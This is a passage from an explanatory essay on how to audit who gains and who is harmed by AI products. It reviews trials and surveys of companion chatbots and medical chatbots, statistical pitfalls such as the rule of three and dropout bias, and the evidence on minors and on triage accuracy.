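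Auditors who name groups in advance can miss groups nobody has thought of. Zhao and colleagues found that the effect of giving up AI depended on how long people had had a ChatGPT account, but not on how much time they spent with AI each day. An auditor who had asked only about heavy daily use would have missed the difference.

Machine learning can search many characteristics at once to find the people a product affects most, but it also picks up chance patterns. *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) simulates a treatment that had no effect on anyone. Sorting people by the algorithm's raw predictions still produced groups with apparently different effects. The remedy is to search for groups in one part of the data and estimate their effects in another. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) applies the same separation to audits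 of language models. Even a careful search can miss real differences if there are many characteristics and few participants.

Searching combinations of traits is worthwhile because a product can harm people with a particular combination even when checks on each trait alone find nothing wrong. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine an algorithm that accepts every black man and every white woman but rejects every black woman and every white man. It accepts half of each sex and half of each race, so a check on sex or race alone finds no problem. They call this fairness gerrymandering. A companion app could follow the same pattern if it helped shy boys and outgoing girls but harmed outgoing boys and shy girls.

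Ten yes-or-no characteristics give 1,024 combinations. Kearns and colleagues prove that checking all such groups is computationally hard in the worst case, though ordinary learning methods often manage it in practice. They also point out that the definition of a group must be restricted, since any imperfect algorithm is unfair to the group of people it got wrong. Similarly, a group made up of everyone a product harmed will always have a harm rate of 100%, so an auditor needs groups that somebody could describe before the harm happened.

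### Rare harms and the rule of three

Some harms are so serious that one case in 10,000 users matters, but a trial may well contain none. If nobody among n people was harmed, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the rate of harm is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and it works for more than about 30 people. To derive it, let p be the true rate, so the chance that none of n independent people is harmed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who reported complication rates of zero.

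If all 1,000 people in a trial had the product and none had a serious event, the result is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3%, or 30,000 people among 10 million users. If half of them were in the comparison group, the limit is 0.6%, or 60,000 people. The rule also applies to subgroups. If only 50 of the people with the app were minors and none came to harm, the limit for minors is 6%, which doesn't rule out the 5% rate in the invented app. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take 30,000 people with the product and no cases among them.

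A study that finds no cases of harm may also have missed some. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, in how many patients and for how long. If nobody asked the participants about self-harm, the absence of reports is very weak evidence that none occurred.

Tests of an AI model raise the same issue. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates failures after release by multiplying the failure rate in testing by the expected number of queries. If a company collected 9,000 test responses and found no failures, the rate could still be 0.033%, or 333 failures per million queries. If the tests were not independent, the rate could be higher still. The 9,000 responses per model in that paper came from 90 prompts, so a clean result would be weak evidence about any other prompt.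 *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that for any limit on the number of tests, there is a harm rate below which a clean result is not informative evidence of safety.

What counts as a failure may also depend on the user. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) scores a chatbot's advice by the likely harm to a particular person. Advising somebody with no income to take on a large debt gets the worst score, though the same advice might be ordinary for somebody else.

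### How a harmed group drops out of the data

All these methods measure effects only on the people in the data. Kallus warns that if a study leaves out some real users, the fraction harmed in the study may differ from the fraction harmed among all users. Researchers can correct for this by reweighting if recorded characteristics explain who is missing, but otherwise any correction is a guess.

Trials often exclude minors. Guingrich and Graziano's participants were between 18 and 72, so their results are not evidence about 14-year-olds. A reader can compare the age of the youngest participant with that of the youngest users, and check the eligibility criteria for other rules that exclude groups of users. Zhao and colleagues admitted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably left out some of those who depend on it most.

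People who are doing badly may also stop answering surveys. Only 37% of the Character.AI users in *Living with AI Companions* (2026) answered the second survey, about a year later. A gap between the number of people who started a study and the number in its results is a warning sign, especially if one group lost more people than the other. In Zhao and colleagues' study, 76% of those who had stopped for two weeks answered the follow-up survey, against 66% of the comparison group. The lasting drop in loneliness they report may therefore partly reflect who replied.

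A worst-case calculation shows how much harm dropouts could hide. In Guingrich and Graziano's study, about 12 of the 90 people in the chatbot group dropped out, and the analysis covered only those who finished. If the chatbot had harmed all 12, it would have harmed at least 13% of the group, and the results would not have shown that harm. Slightly more people dropped out of the comparison group, about 16 of 93, so there is no sign that the chatbot drove people away.

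Minors who sign up with a false birthdate are counted as adults, so harm to them is missing from the measured loss among minors. Suppose half of the invented app's minors, including half of those it harms, signed up as adults. The apparent gain per adult would barely change, from 0.1 to 0.09 points, but the measured loss among minors would fall by half, from 10,000 wellbeing-years to 5,000. A reader should be suspicious if ages come only from users' own declarations or if a surprising number of accounts belong to people just old enough to join, though age checks also make mistakes.

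Some people harmed by a product never used it, such as the user's sister or the women whose photographs Grok altered. A study that recruits only from a company's users misses them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, included non-users in a trial at a Chinese hospital. They picked doctors at random, then offered a chatbot to a random half of those doctors' patients before their appointments. They compared the other half with patients of doctors who had no chatbot patients, to measure how some patients' access to the chatbot affected those without it.

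They found no such effect. But only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it. That was about one in twelve of all those doctors' patients, so any effect on the others would have been hard to detect. To study a companion app, researchers could assign whole households or school classes in the same way.

Low take-up can also make a product's effect on the people who use it look smaller than it is. Offering patients a chatbot reduced the share who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage points. Chen and colleagues estimate that the reduction was 27 points among those who used the chatbot because it was offered.

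## Who gains and who is harmed by AI companions

Randomised trials of companion chatbots have nearly always recruited adults. They provide fairly good evidence that a conversation makes adults feel less lonely for a while, but weak evidence that weeks of conversations leave them better off. Researchers have published many figures on minors' use of companions but hardly any on how that use affects them.

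### Fifteen minutes of relief

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports the strongest results in favour of companions. The researchers paid people online to rate their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after 15 minutes of a single activity. Chatting with an AI companion reduced average loneliness about as much (from 33.5 to 26.8) as chatting with another participant (from 38.4 to 31.3). Watching YouTube made no significant difference, and people who did nothing became lonelier. The groups were small, with 54 people talking to the chatbot and 46 to a human, partly because about half of the 601 recruits failed a comprehension check. The pattern was the same when the researchers included those people.

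In a larger experiment, 1,381 people talked to one of three chatbots built on the same language model. A caring companion lowered loneliness by 8.7 points and a businesslike assistant lowered it by 2.1, while a bot that could only do arithmetic, unit conversions and grammar made no difference. People felt far more "heard" by the companion, and in the researchers' analysis that feeling explained most of its advantage. The choice of baseline therefore matters, because if a regulator made every companion as formal as the assistant, users might lose about three quarters of the short-term relief.

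The relief from AI companions doesn't seem to build up. In a week-long experiment, 314 people who talked to a companion every day were on average 5.9 points less lonely just after a session than just before it. Their loneliness also fell by about 0.9 points a day over the week, but it fell by 1.4 points a day among the 362 people who only answered the study's questions, perhaps because the daily check-ins felt supportive. The published version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), describes the effect as "momentary reductions in loneliness". Such relief is worth having, but nobody can convert it into wellbeing-years without knowing how long it lasts.

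Other trials give mixed results. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which daily texting with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot did. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have helped. The review also cites a six-week study of college students in which those who got a companion app designed for wellness improved in emotional and general wellbeing compared with those who didn't get it.

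Many people use AI companions for reasons other than relieving loneliness. In *Chatbot Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) surveyed 404 adults who used companion chatbots at least weekly. Curiosity about the technology made up 31% of the reasons people gave for starting, entertainment 26%, and companionship 12%. Some valued talking about their problems without being judged, while others wanted dinner ideas or characters for a game of Dungeons & Dragons. An auditor who measures only loneliness will miss the gains of people who use the chatbots for fun.

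### Four weeks of conversation

The largest of the longer trials comes from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to create versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship, and randomly assigned one to each participant.

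In a trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who used a warm version of a chatbot for a month had the same emotional health on average as people who used a cold one, with a difference of 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The difference in social health, which combined loneliness and social contact, was 0.04, also compatible with zero. The trial is good evidence that warmth added little over a month, but it had no randomised group without a chatbot. The researchers separately recruited 1,506 people who had only one conversation. Compared with them, people who discussed their feelings with the chatbot for a month were no better off, and people who discussed politics were slightly better off. The researchers think the emotional conversations may have taken the place of something more useful.

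Even a confidence interval this narrow includes a loss as large as the average among the invented app's minors, which is 0.05 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 2 points. The comparison is rough because life satisfaction and emotional health are different measures. But a trial with 2,000 people can find "no discernible effect" even if one participant in twenty has been badly hurt.

The trial did find signs of attachment. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale of 0 to 100, and by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same period, they became sadder when conversations ended. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, which they regard as a sign that dependency is forming. That figure covers everyone in the trial, including people with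 the cold versions. Warmth led to one extra person showing the pattern for every 23 who had a warm version, or about 4 in 100. For warm versions combined with emotional conversations, it was one in every 11. Someone who wants to keep talking to a chatbot also isn't necessarily worse off.

Attachment was strongest with moderately warm versions, and the chatbots people use have been moving in that direction. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that they had become steadily more relationship-seeking. All the models in these trials are now well out of date, so today's companions could have larger or smaller effects.

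Guingrich and Graziano found no significant overall effect on social health in a three-week trial of Replika, but they also looked at who responded most. People who wanted company more at the start tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported a bigger impact on their relationships. But the measure gave the same score to a large improvement in friendships as to a large decline, so an auditor can't tell from this result who gained.

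Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report an OpenAI and MIT study in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Four of the researchers worked at OpenAI. On average, participants ended slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes, as the researchers acknowledge.

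The differences between the versions were tiny. People who used a voice version ended 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than people who typed, on a scale of 1 to 4. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the analysis adjusts for time spent chatting, and voice users chatted for longer.

The finding most relevant to harm is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the study lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less. The researchers adjusted for how lonely and sociable people were at the start, but they didn't assign how much time each person spent with ChatGPT. Someone whose relationship ended during the study might well have become lonelier and also talked to ChatGPT more. The study therefore can't show that heavy use made anyone lonelier, but an auditor should treat heavy use as a reason to look more closely at a user.

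### A year of use

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed people for much longer. The researchers surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the app intensively at the start tended to still use it intensively a year later, and those who did reported lower wellbeing. The same was true of people who used it for companionship and people who told it personal things.

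The effects were very small. Initial use one standard deviation above average was linked, through continued use, to later wellbeing about 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower. On the same assumption about the standard deviation, that is roughly 0.05 points of life satisfaction, or half of what each adult gains from the invented app. Heavy initial use had no significant direct link with wellbeing a year later.

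The authors conclude that less time with other people mainly explains the link between chatbot use and lower wellbeing. Their coefficients don't fit this conclusion well. The part of the link that runs through time with others is −0.02, while the remaining part is larger, at −0.05 or −0.06, though not statistically significant. They also measured time with others only in the second survey, along with chatbot use and wellbeing, so it is possible that having fewer friends around led people both to use the app and to be unhappy.

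These users were not randomly assigned to the app, and only 37% came back. Many of the others had left Prolific, the website the researchers used for recruitment, but heavy users and people with higher wellbeing were both less likely to return. The researchers applied a statistical correction, which works only to the extent that the factors they recorded explain who left. The loss of heavy users is a serious weakness because they are the group at issue, and it could have hidden either harm or contentment.

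Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. When people used chatbots more for social purposes, they later reported more loneliness on a single-question measure. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected. Folk and Dunn urge caution because the analysis was exploratory. The finding that lonely people seek out chatbots depends least on the choice of measure. It also means that a simple comparison of users with non-users will make chatbots look bad.

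Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, describes research in which companions improved users' mental health but damaged their offline relationships. If that holds up, some users may both gain and lose, and a user's partner could be harmed even when the user truthfully reports a gain.

### Which adults do well

Averages over all adults don't show how much people differ. Liu and colleagues sorted 404 users into seven types by their habits, loneliness and scores for problematic use, meaning compulsive use that disrupts the rest of life.

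| Type of user | Share | Loneliness | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-adjusted moderate | 23% | Low | In between |
| Fulfilled dependent | 18% | Below average | Highest |
| Lonely light | 15% | High | In between |
| Lonely moderate | 14% | High | Highest |
| AI-wary light | 12% | Low | Lowest |
| Socially challenged frequent | 11% | High | In between |
| Disengaged light | 8% | Average | In between |

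Both "fulfilled dependent" and "lonely moderate" users have high scores for problematic use. The fulfilled dependents have decent social lives and say that the chatbot helps them with other people, while the lonely moderates see few people. A rule that limited every heavy user's time would treat the two types alike. The survey was taken at a single point in time, so it can't show whether the chatbot made the lonely moderates lonely or whether lonely people became that type of user.

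The types are also poorly separated. A silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, measures whether people are closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. The score here was −0.04, so people were on average no closer to their own type than to the nearest other one. The table is useful for showing the range of users, but an auditor couldn't rely on it to identify the individuals at risk.

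Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, divided 467 adult users into five profiles according to how close they felt to their AI companion and how useful they found it. The profiles explained 34% of the variation in how close and cared for the AI made users feel, but only 4% of the variation in loneliness. A company could therefore report that its most devoted users feel deeply connected, but that would be weak evidence about whether they are lonely.

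People in the most attached profile were also the least lonely, averaging 2.63 on a 7-point scale, compared with 4.05 for people who treated the AI purely as an object. This goes against the common image of attached users as isolated people. But the most attached profile contained only about 30 people, and it is unknown whether the attachment or the lower loneliness came first. By contrast, Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with few social contacts who sought emotional support from companions had lower wellbeing.

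Interviews can reveal effects that the scales miss. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) reports interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI companions and concludes that the same systems intensified whatever emotional state people brought to them, for better or worse. In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 long-term users, who described unsolicited sexual content, emotional dependency and safety measures that made them feel stigmatised.

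Some of the distress came from changes the companies made. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, users who had built a relationship around it grieved. A regulator who withdrew a companion would have to count similar grief as a harm. Eom and colleagues recruited on Reddit forums for enthusiasts, so we can't tell from their interviews how common these experiences are.

### What is known about minors

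Surveys of teenagers give very different figures depending on the question. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that advises parents about media, asked 1,060 teenagers about AI companions in 2025. Nearly three quarters had used one, and more than half used one at least a few times a month, but only 12% had used one for emotional or mental health support. The Pew Research Center asked about chatbots in general and also found 12% for emotional support or advice, in results from February 2026. The three-quarters figure includes teenagers who once talked to a cartoon character for fun, so anyone who cites it as the number at risk is exaggerating.

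In a study by the research organisation RAND, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. They found that 19%, or about 8.2 million people nationally, had used a chatbot for mental health advice, and that 43% of those did so at least monthly. People aged 18 to 21 had more than three times the odds of having sought such advice as those aged 12 to 14, so the share among minors must be below 19%.

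Of those who had asked for advice, 92% called it somewhat or very helpful. This is the best evidence that young people gain something, but it measures satisfaction, and a chatbot that agreed with everything a troubled teenager said might get the same rating. McBain and colleagues also found that 63% had told nobody about asking. Some of them probably had nobody they wanted to tell, and the chatbot may have been better than nothing for them.

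There is very little evidence on outcomes. Parents have brought lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers who had been using chatbots heavily, and some teenagers have reported conversations that made them uncomfortable. If a chatbot did contribute to a death, that would be a terrible harm, and it would show that such harm can happen. We still couldn't work out how often it happens, because nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported or how many teenagers in a similar mental state a chatbot helped.

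The gap in research on minors exists partly because adults are easier to recruit. De Freitas, Guingrich, Kirk and their colleagues all relied on adults, as did the year-long surveys, and the websites where researchers recruit participants cheaply are mostly for adults. Ethics boards also make children harder to study, because they generally want a parent's permission as well as the child's agreement and are reluctant to let researchers give children a product they suspect is harmful. Several companies have also closed their companion features to minors.

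Requiring parental permission also biases a study. A teenager who hides her chatbot from her parents can't join a study that they have to approve. If 63% of young people who seek mental health advice from chatbots have told nobody, such a study would miss many of the users who matter most. Zhao and colleagues paid adults to give up AI for a while. A similar approach would be easier to defend to an ethics board than giving a chatbot to children who have never had one, but it still wouldn't reach the teenagers who keep their use secret.

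### Age as a dividing line

The common claim that AI companions help adults and hurt teenagers has therefore been tested only for adults, and those results are not very clear. Adults get short-term relief, but nobody has shown that they get lasting gains, and some become attached in ways that look unhealthy. There is no good estimate of the average effect on teenagers.

Some users of every age probably gain and others lose. Among adults, loneliness, small social networks and what people use the chatbot for are all associated with different outcomes, and there is no reason to think these differences begin at 18. Evidence from adults also doesn't support the assumption that younger people become dependent more easily. Fang and colleagues found that older participants were slightly more likely to become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, although that analysis was exploratory and none of the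 participants were teenagers.

There are still decent reasons to protect minors more. They have less experience of relationships and less control over their circumstances, and they would lose more years of life in the worst outcomes. A regulator can openly argue for precaution on these grounds, but can't cite the existing trials as proof that AI companions leave teenagers worse off on average.

An average gain among adults can hide serious harm to some of them. In the invented app example, 900,000 adults gain 0.1 points each. A trial of a real app might find the same average if 855,000 adults gained about 0.21 points and 45,000 adults, or 5%, lost 2 points. The adults' total would still be +90,000 wellbeing-years, but there would be nine times as many badly harmed adults as badly harmed minors, and an age limit would protect none of those adults.

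### OpenAI's figures on users in crisis

Companies have far more data than researchers, and OpenAI has published some of it. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these groups would include roughly 1.2 million, 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. The groups may overlap, so adding them could overstate the total.

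The figures show that a great many people in serious trouble talk to ChatGPT, and that how it responds to them matters a great deal. They are also a reasonable guide to how much OpenAI should spend on responding well. They don't show that ChatGPT harmed anyone, because the 0.15% would be the same whether the chatbot had talked every one of those people out of suicide or encouraged them. People in crisis look for someone to talk to, and OpenAI published no comparable rate for similar people who don't use ChatGPT.

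Small detection errors also matter when the thing being counted is rare. OpenAI itself said that small differences in measurement can change the figures considerably. If its system wrongly flagged 0.1% of unaffected users as suicidal, about two thirds of the reported 0.15% would be false alarms. The system will also miss people who never mention how they feel.

The number of people affected over a year can't be worked out from weekly shares. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning each week, the yearly share could be anywhere from 0.15%, if they are the same people every week, to nearly 8%, if they are different people each week. A small group in lasting trouble needs quite a different response from a large number of people who each have one dreadful week.

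OpenAI gave no breakdown by age, so the figures don't show whether teenagers are more at risk. It also reported that an updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards. That measures what ChatGPT wrote, not what happened to the people who read it. OpenAI could learn more by giving a new model to a random half of its users first and comparing how many in each half showed signs of crisis over the following months, separately for adults and minors.

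## Who gains and who is harmed by medical chatbots

People who can't see a doctor probably have the most to gain from medical chatbots. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Eastern Africa had 0.9 general practitioners per 10,000 people between 2018 and 2022, compared with 12.8 in Western Europe. A chatbot may be the only help available to someone who lives a day's travel from a clinic, whereas someone with a good doctor nearby may have a better option.

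The right baseline therefore differs between users. A company that compares its chatbot with no advice at all will overstate the benefit to the many people who would otherwise have made an appointment. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice on when to seek care, cites a survey by the health research organisation KFF. Among people who used AI for health information, 41% said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider.

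### Evidence from Kenyan clinics

The best evidence that AI can help where doctors are scarce comes from Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. Penda gave some of them AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. After a red signal, the officer has to read the warning before continuing.

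*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in visits with it, or about one fewer treatment error in every 14 visits. Among patients whose clinician had the tool, 3.8% said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI. The reviewers saw only the notes, so some of the improvement may have been in note-taking.

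A randomised trial of the same tool makes that more likely. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. Expert reviewers again preferred the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans of the officers who had the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers concluded that any benefit is probably modest. Officers fully followed the tool's most urgent advice only a fifth of the time, and reviewers judged about 4% of that advice unsafe or inappropriate.

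These studies are weak evidence about patients who use a chatbot alone. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Kenyan clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect. She heard the murmur through a stethoscope, which a parent at home wouldn't have. A trained officer can also reject bad advice.

Li and colleagues tested a chatbot that patients used themselves, in a trial of 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces, 59% of them rural. Everyone talked to the chatbot, and a random half first received short training videos on how to use it. The trial had no ordinary-care group, partly because doctors were so scarce, so the researchers compared the chatbot with recordings of 110 ordinary consultations. With trained patients, the chatbot scored 4.13 for diagnosis, against 2.86 for the clinics. That is encouraging, but the comparison was not randomised, and the researchers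 scored the conversations without measuring whether the patients got better.

Other chatbots, such as those that help people prepare for an appointment, mainly benefit people who already have a doctor. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes an experiment with such chatbots that was offered to 5,960 American adults. Users of the specialised versions felt prepared more often than users of a basic chatbot, and clinicians rated the versions about equally safe.

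### When the public uses a chatbot alone

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of chatbots with 1,298 British adults. The researchers gave each person one or two of ten medical scenarios written by three doctors. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used web searches or their own knowledge.

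When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

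The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of their conversations with participants, compared with 95% when they had the full text. Participants named a relevant condition only about half as often as the models did. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, a third of them correct, and participants were poor at picking the right one.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them the first message left out important information, and only seven of those 16 people added symptoms later. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

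These failures probably fall hardest on people who describe their symptoms poorly. A nurse with the cinema headache would say that it came on suddenly, because she knows that doctors ask about that. The chatbot would then have nearly the full scenario, and the models did well when they had all of it. Somebody who writes only that his head hurts gives the chatbot little information, and he is also less likely to know which of its suggestions fits. This is an inference from a small number of transcripts. The participants also worked from a doctor's description of the symptoms. Real patients have to notice their symptoms themselves, but they have a much stronger reason to keep asking.

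The models Bean and colleagues tested date from 2024, and today's are far better at medical questions. The researchers expected this improvement but thought it unclear whether ordinary users would benefit. There seems to be no direct repeat of the study with current models and members of the public. Simulations are a poor substitute, because when the researchers replaced the participants with AI "patients", the simulated patients did better than the real ones, and their results hardly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult.

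### What chatbots leave out

The closest evidence on a newer model comes from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), whose test uses 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a scan or starting a drug, by how much harm taking or omitting each one could cause. The researchers then scored 20 language models and four AI tools that look up medical sources.

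Following the systems' recommendations directly would have risked severe harm in 2.9% of cases for the best system and 24.6% for the worst. Omissions, such as a missing test, accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. These are potential harms, and the scoring was strict, often counting an action as missing when the answer merely implied it. But in *IatroBench* (2026), another test of clinical omissions, all six models also had higher average scores for harm by omission than for harm by bad advice. Omissions are a particular problem for patients using a chatbot on their own, because most won't notice that a plan lacks a blood test, as a doctor might.

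Wu and colleagues also scored doing nothing, which risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than even the worst system did. This supports the access argument less strongly than it appears to, because many of the actions were tests and prescriptions, which patients without a doctor, who may most need the advice, may be unable to get.

The researchers also ran a randomised study in which 101 physicians worked on the cases with and without AI. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans, but they left out many of its good recommendations and still scored below many AI systems working alone. On average, they exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it. If trained doctors miss good advice from a much newer model, patients probably do too.

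### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues had tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). It had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks or within 24 to 48 hours, and going to an emergency department. In 52% of its answers on emergencies, it chose something less urgent than an emergency department, and the figure got a lot of attention.

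That figure comes from 64 answers about two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The supplementary results, which include four more obvious emergencies, are more informative.

| Case | Right advice | Answers | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis, torn aorta | Emergency department | 128 | None |
| Asthma attack | Emergency department | 32 | 88% not urgent enough |
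| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Emergency department | 32 | 16% not urgent enough |
| Minor complaints, with measurements or test results | Stay at home | 64 | 34% too urgent |
| Minor complaints, symptoms only | Stay at home | 64 | 95% too urgent |

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 cases to six leading models, but not to ChatGPT Health. On the asthma and ketoacidosis cases, the models' advice was too relaxed 17% of the time with the original prompts, which forced them to answer with a letter. The rate was 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer in prose, and 21% when they asked for a letter in reply to the rewritten cases.

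All of the prose answers that failed had recommended seeing someone the same day, which the scoring treated as "within 24 to 48 hours". Across all 60 cases, 60% of the prose answers gave advice that depended on something the patient should check or report, such as telling them to go to the emergency department if their blood glucose was above a certain level. A physician who reviewed a sample rated 20 of 23 answers safe and disagreed with the original standard on asthma. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots fail people in emergencies. But advice that depends on a blood glucose reading only works for people who have a glucose meter and use it.

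Advice that is too urgent also does harm. A needless trip to the emergency department can cost a day's wages and adds to crowding, which *CARE-Bench* links to delays and worse outcomes for patients. Some of those patients will never have used a chatbot. Users may also find it hard to tell when advice is not urgent enough. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots underestimated 23 psychiatric emergencies and reported high confidence every time.

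### Differences between patients

In the table above, people who could quote a measurement or a test result were far less likely to be sent to a doctor unnecessarily. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found a similar gap, with prose answers right 85% of the time for cases with such data and 73% for cases with symptoms only. Patients with a home blood pressure monitor and online access to their test results will therefore tend to get better advice, and these patients are more likely to be well off.

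Evidence on sex and race is less clear. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect from changing the patient's stated race or gender or mentioning a barrier to care. But in urgent cases, the odds of advice that was not urgent enough were 1.96 times as high for Black patients as for white ones (confidence interval 0.51 to 7.53). The estimate for women compared with men was also 1.96. These results are compatible with both no difference and a very large one. *Dr. Bias* (2025) examined the wording of advice and found only marginal differences between men and women, but it found that answers for intersex people and some ethnic minorities were harder to read. The largest gaps roughly doubled when the researchers combined sex and ethnicity.

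*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) points out that models give worse answers to questions with typos, so people with little education may get systematically worse advice. *MIRA* (2026) tests for a related problem, where a chatbot answers simple language fluently but omits key medical content.

There is some evidence against a literacy gap. *SymptomAI* (2026) tested a chatbot that suggests possible diagnoses and found no difference in accuracy by users' self-rated medical literacy, and only a slight advantage for people confident in finding health information online. But self-ratings can be unreliable. In Li and colleagues' trial, participants without the training rated their awareness of their health needs at 3.72 on average, while assessors rated it at 2.34.

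Older people did better than one might expect. *SymptomAI* was more accurate for them, perhaps because they had more experience of illness. Li and colleagues' training videos raised health awareness twice as much among people aged 40 and over as among younger people.

The people who are supposed to gain access to care through medical chatbots can be the hardest to serve. The same videos helped rural participants less than urban ones. The chatbot understood more than 200 Chinese dialects but covered some regional ones poorly, which is a problem for people who would rather speak than type. In an early pilot, only four of ten people in mountainous areas could finish a consultation until engineers adapted the system to bad connections.

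Children hardly appear in these tests of chatbots. In all of Ramaswamy and colleagues' cases, a man or woman asked about their own symptoms, and Bean and colleagues recruited only adults to play the patients. Li and colleagues say that parents consulting about a child were underrepresented in their trial, though they made up 18% of the ordinary consultations. In the Kenyan trial, by contrast, about 38% of patients were under 18, and the tool's effect did not seem to vary with age, but a clinical officer examined them.

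A parent who asks a chatbot about a baby has to describe symptoms the baby can't report, and the baby bears the risk of what the parent decides. Retelling a case can change it. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues had the cases rewritten in patients' words, one version made a relative the narrator. They replaced that version because a physician thought the rewriting had altered the case.

### Separate groups or the same people on different days

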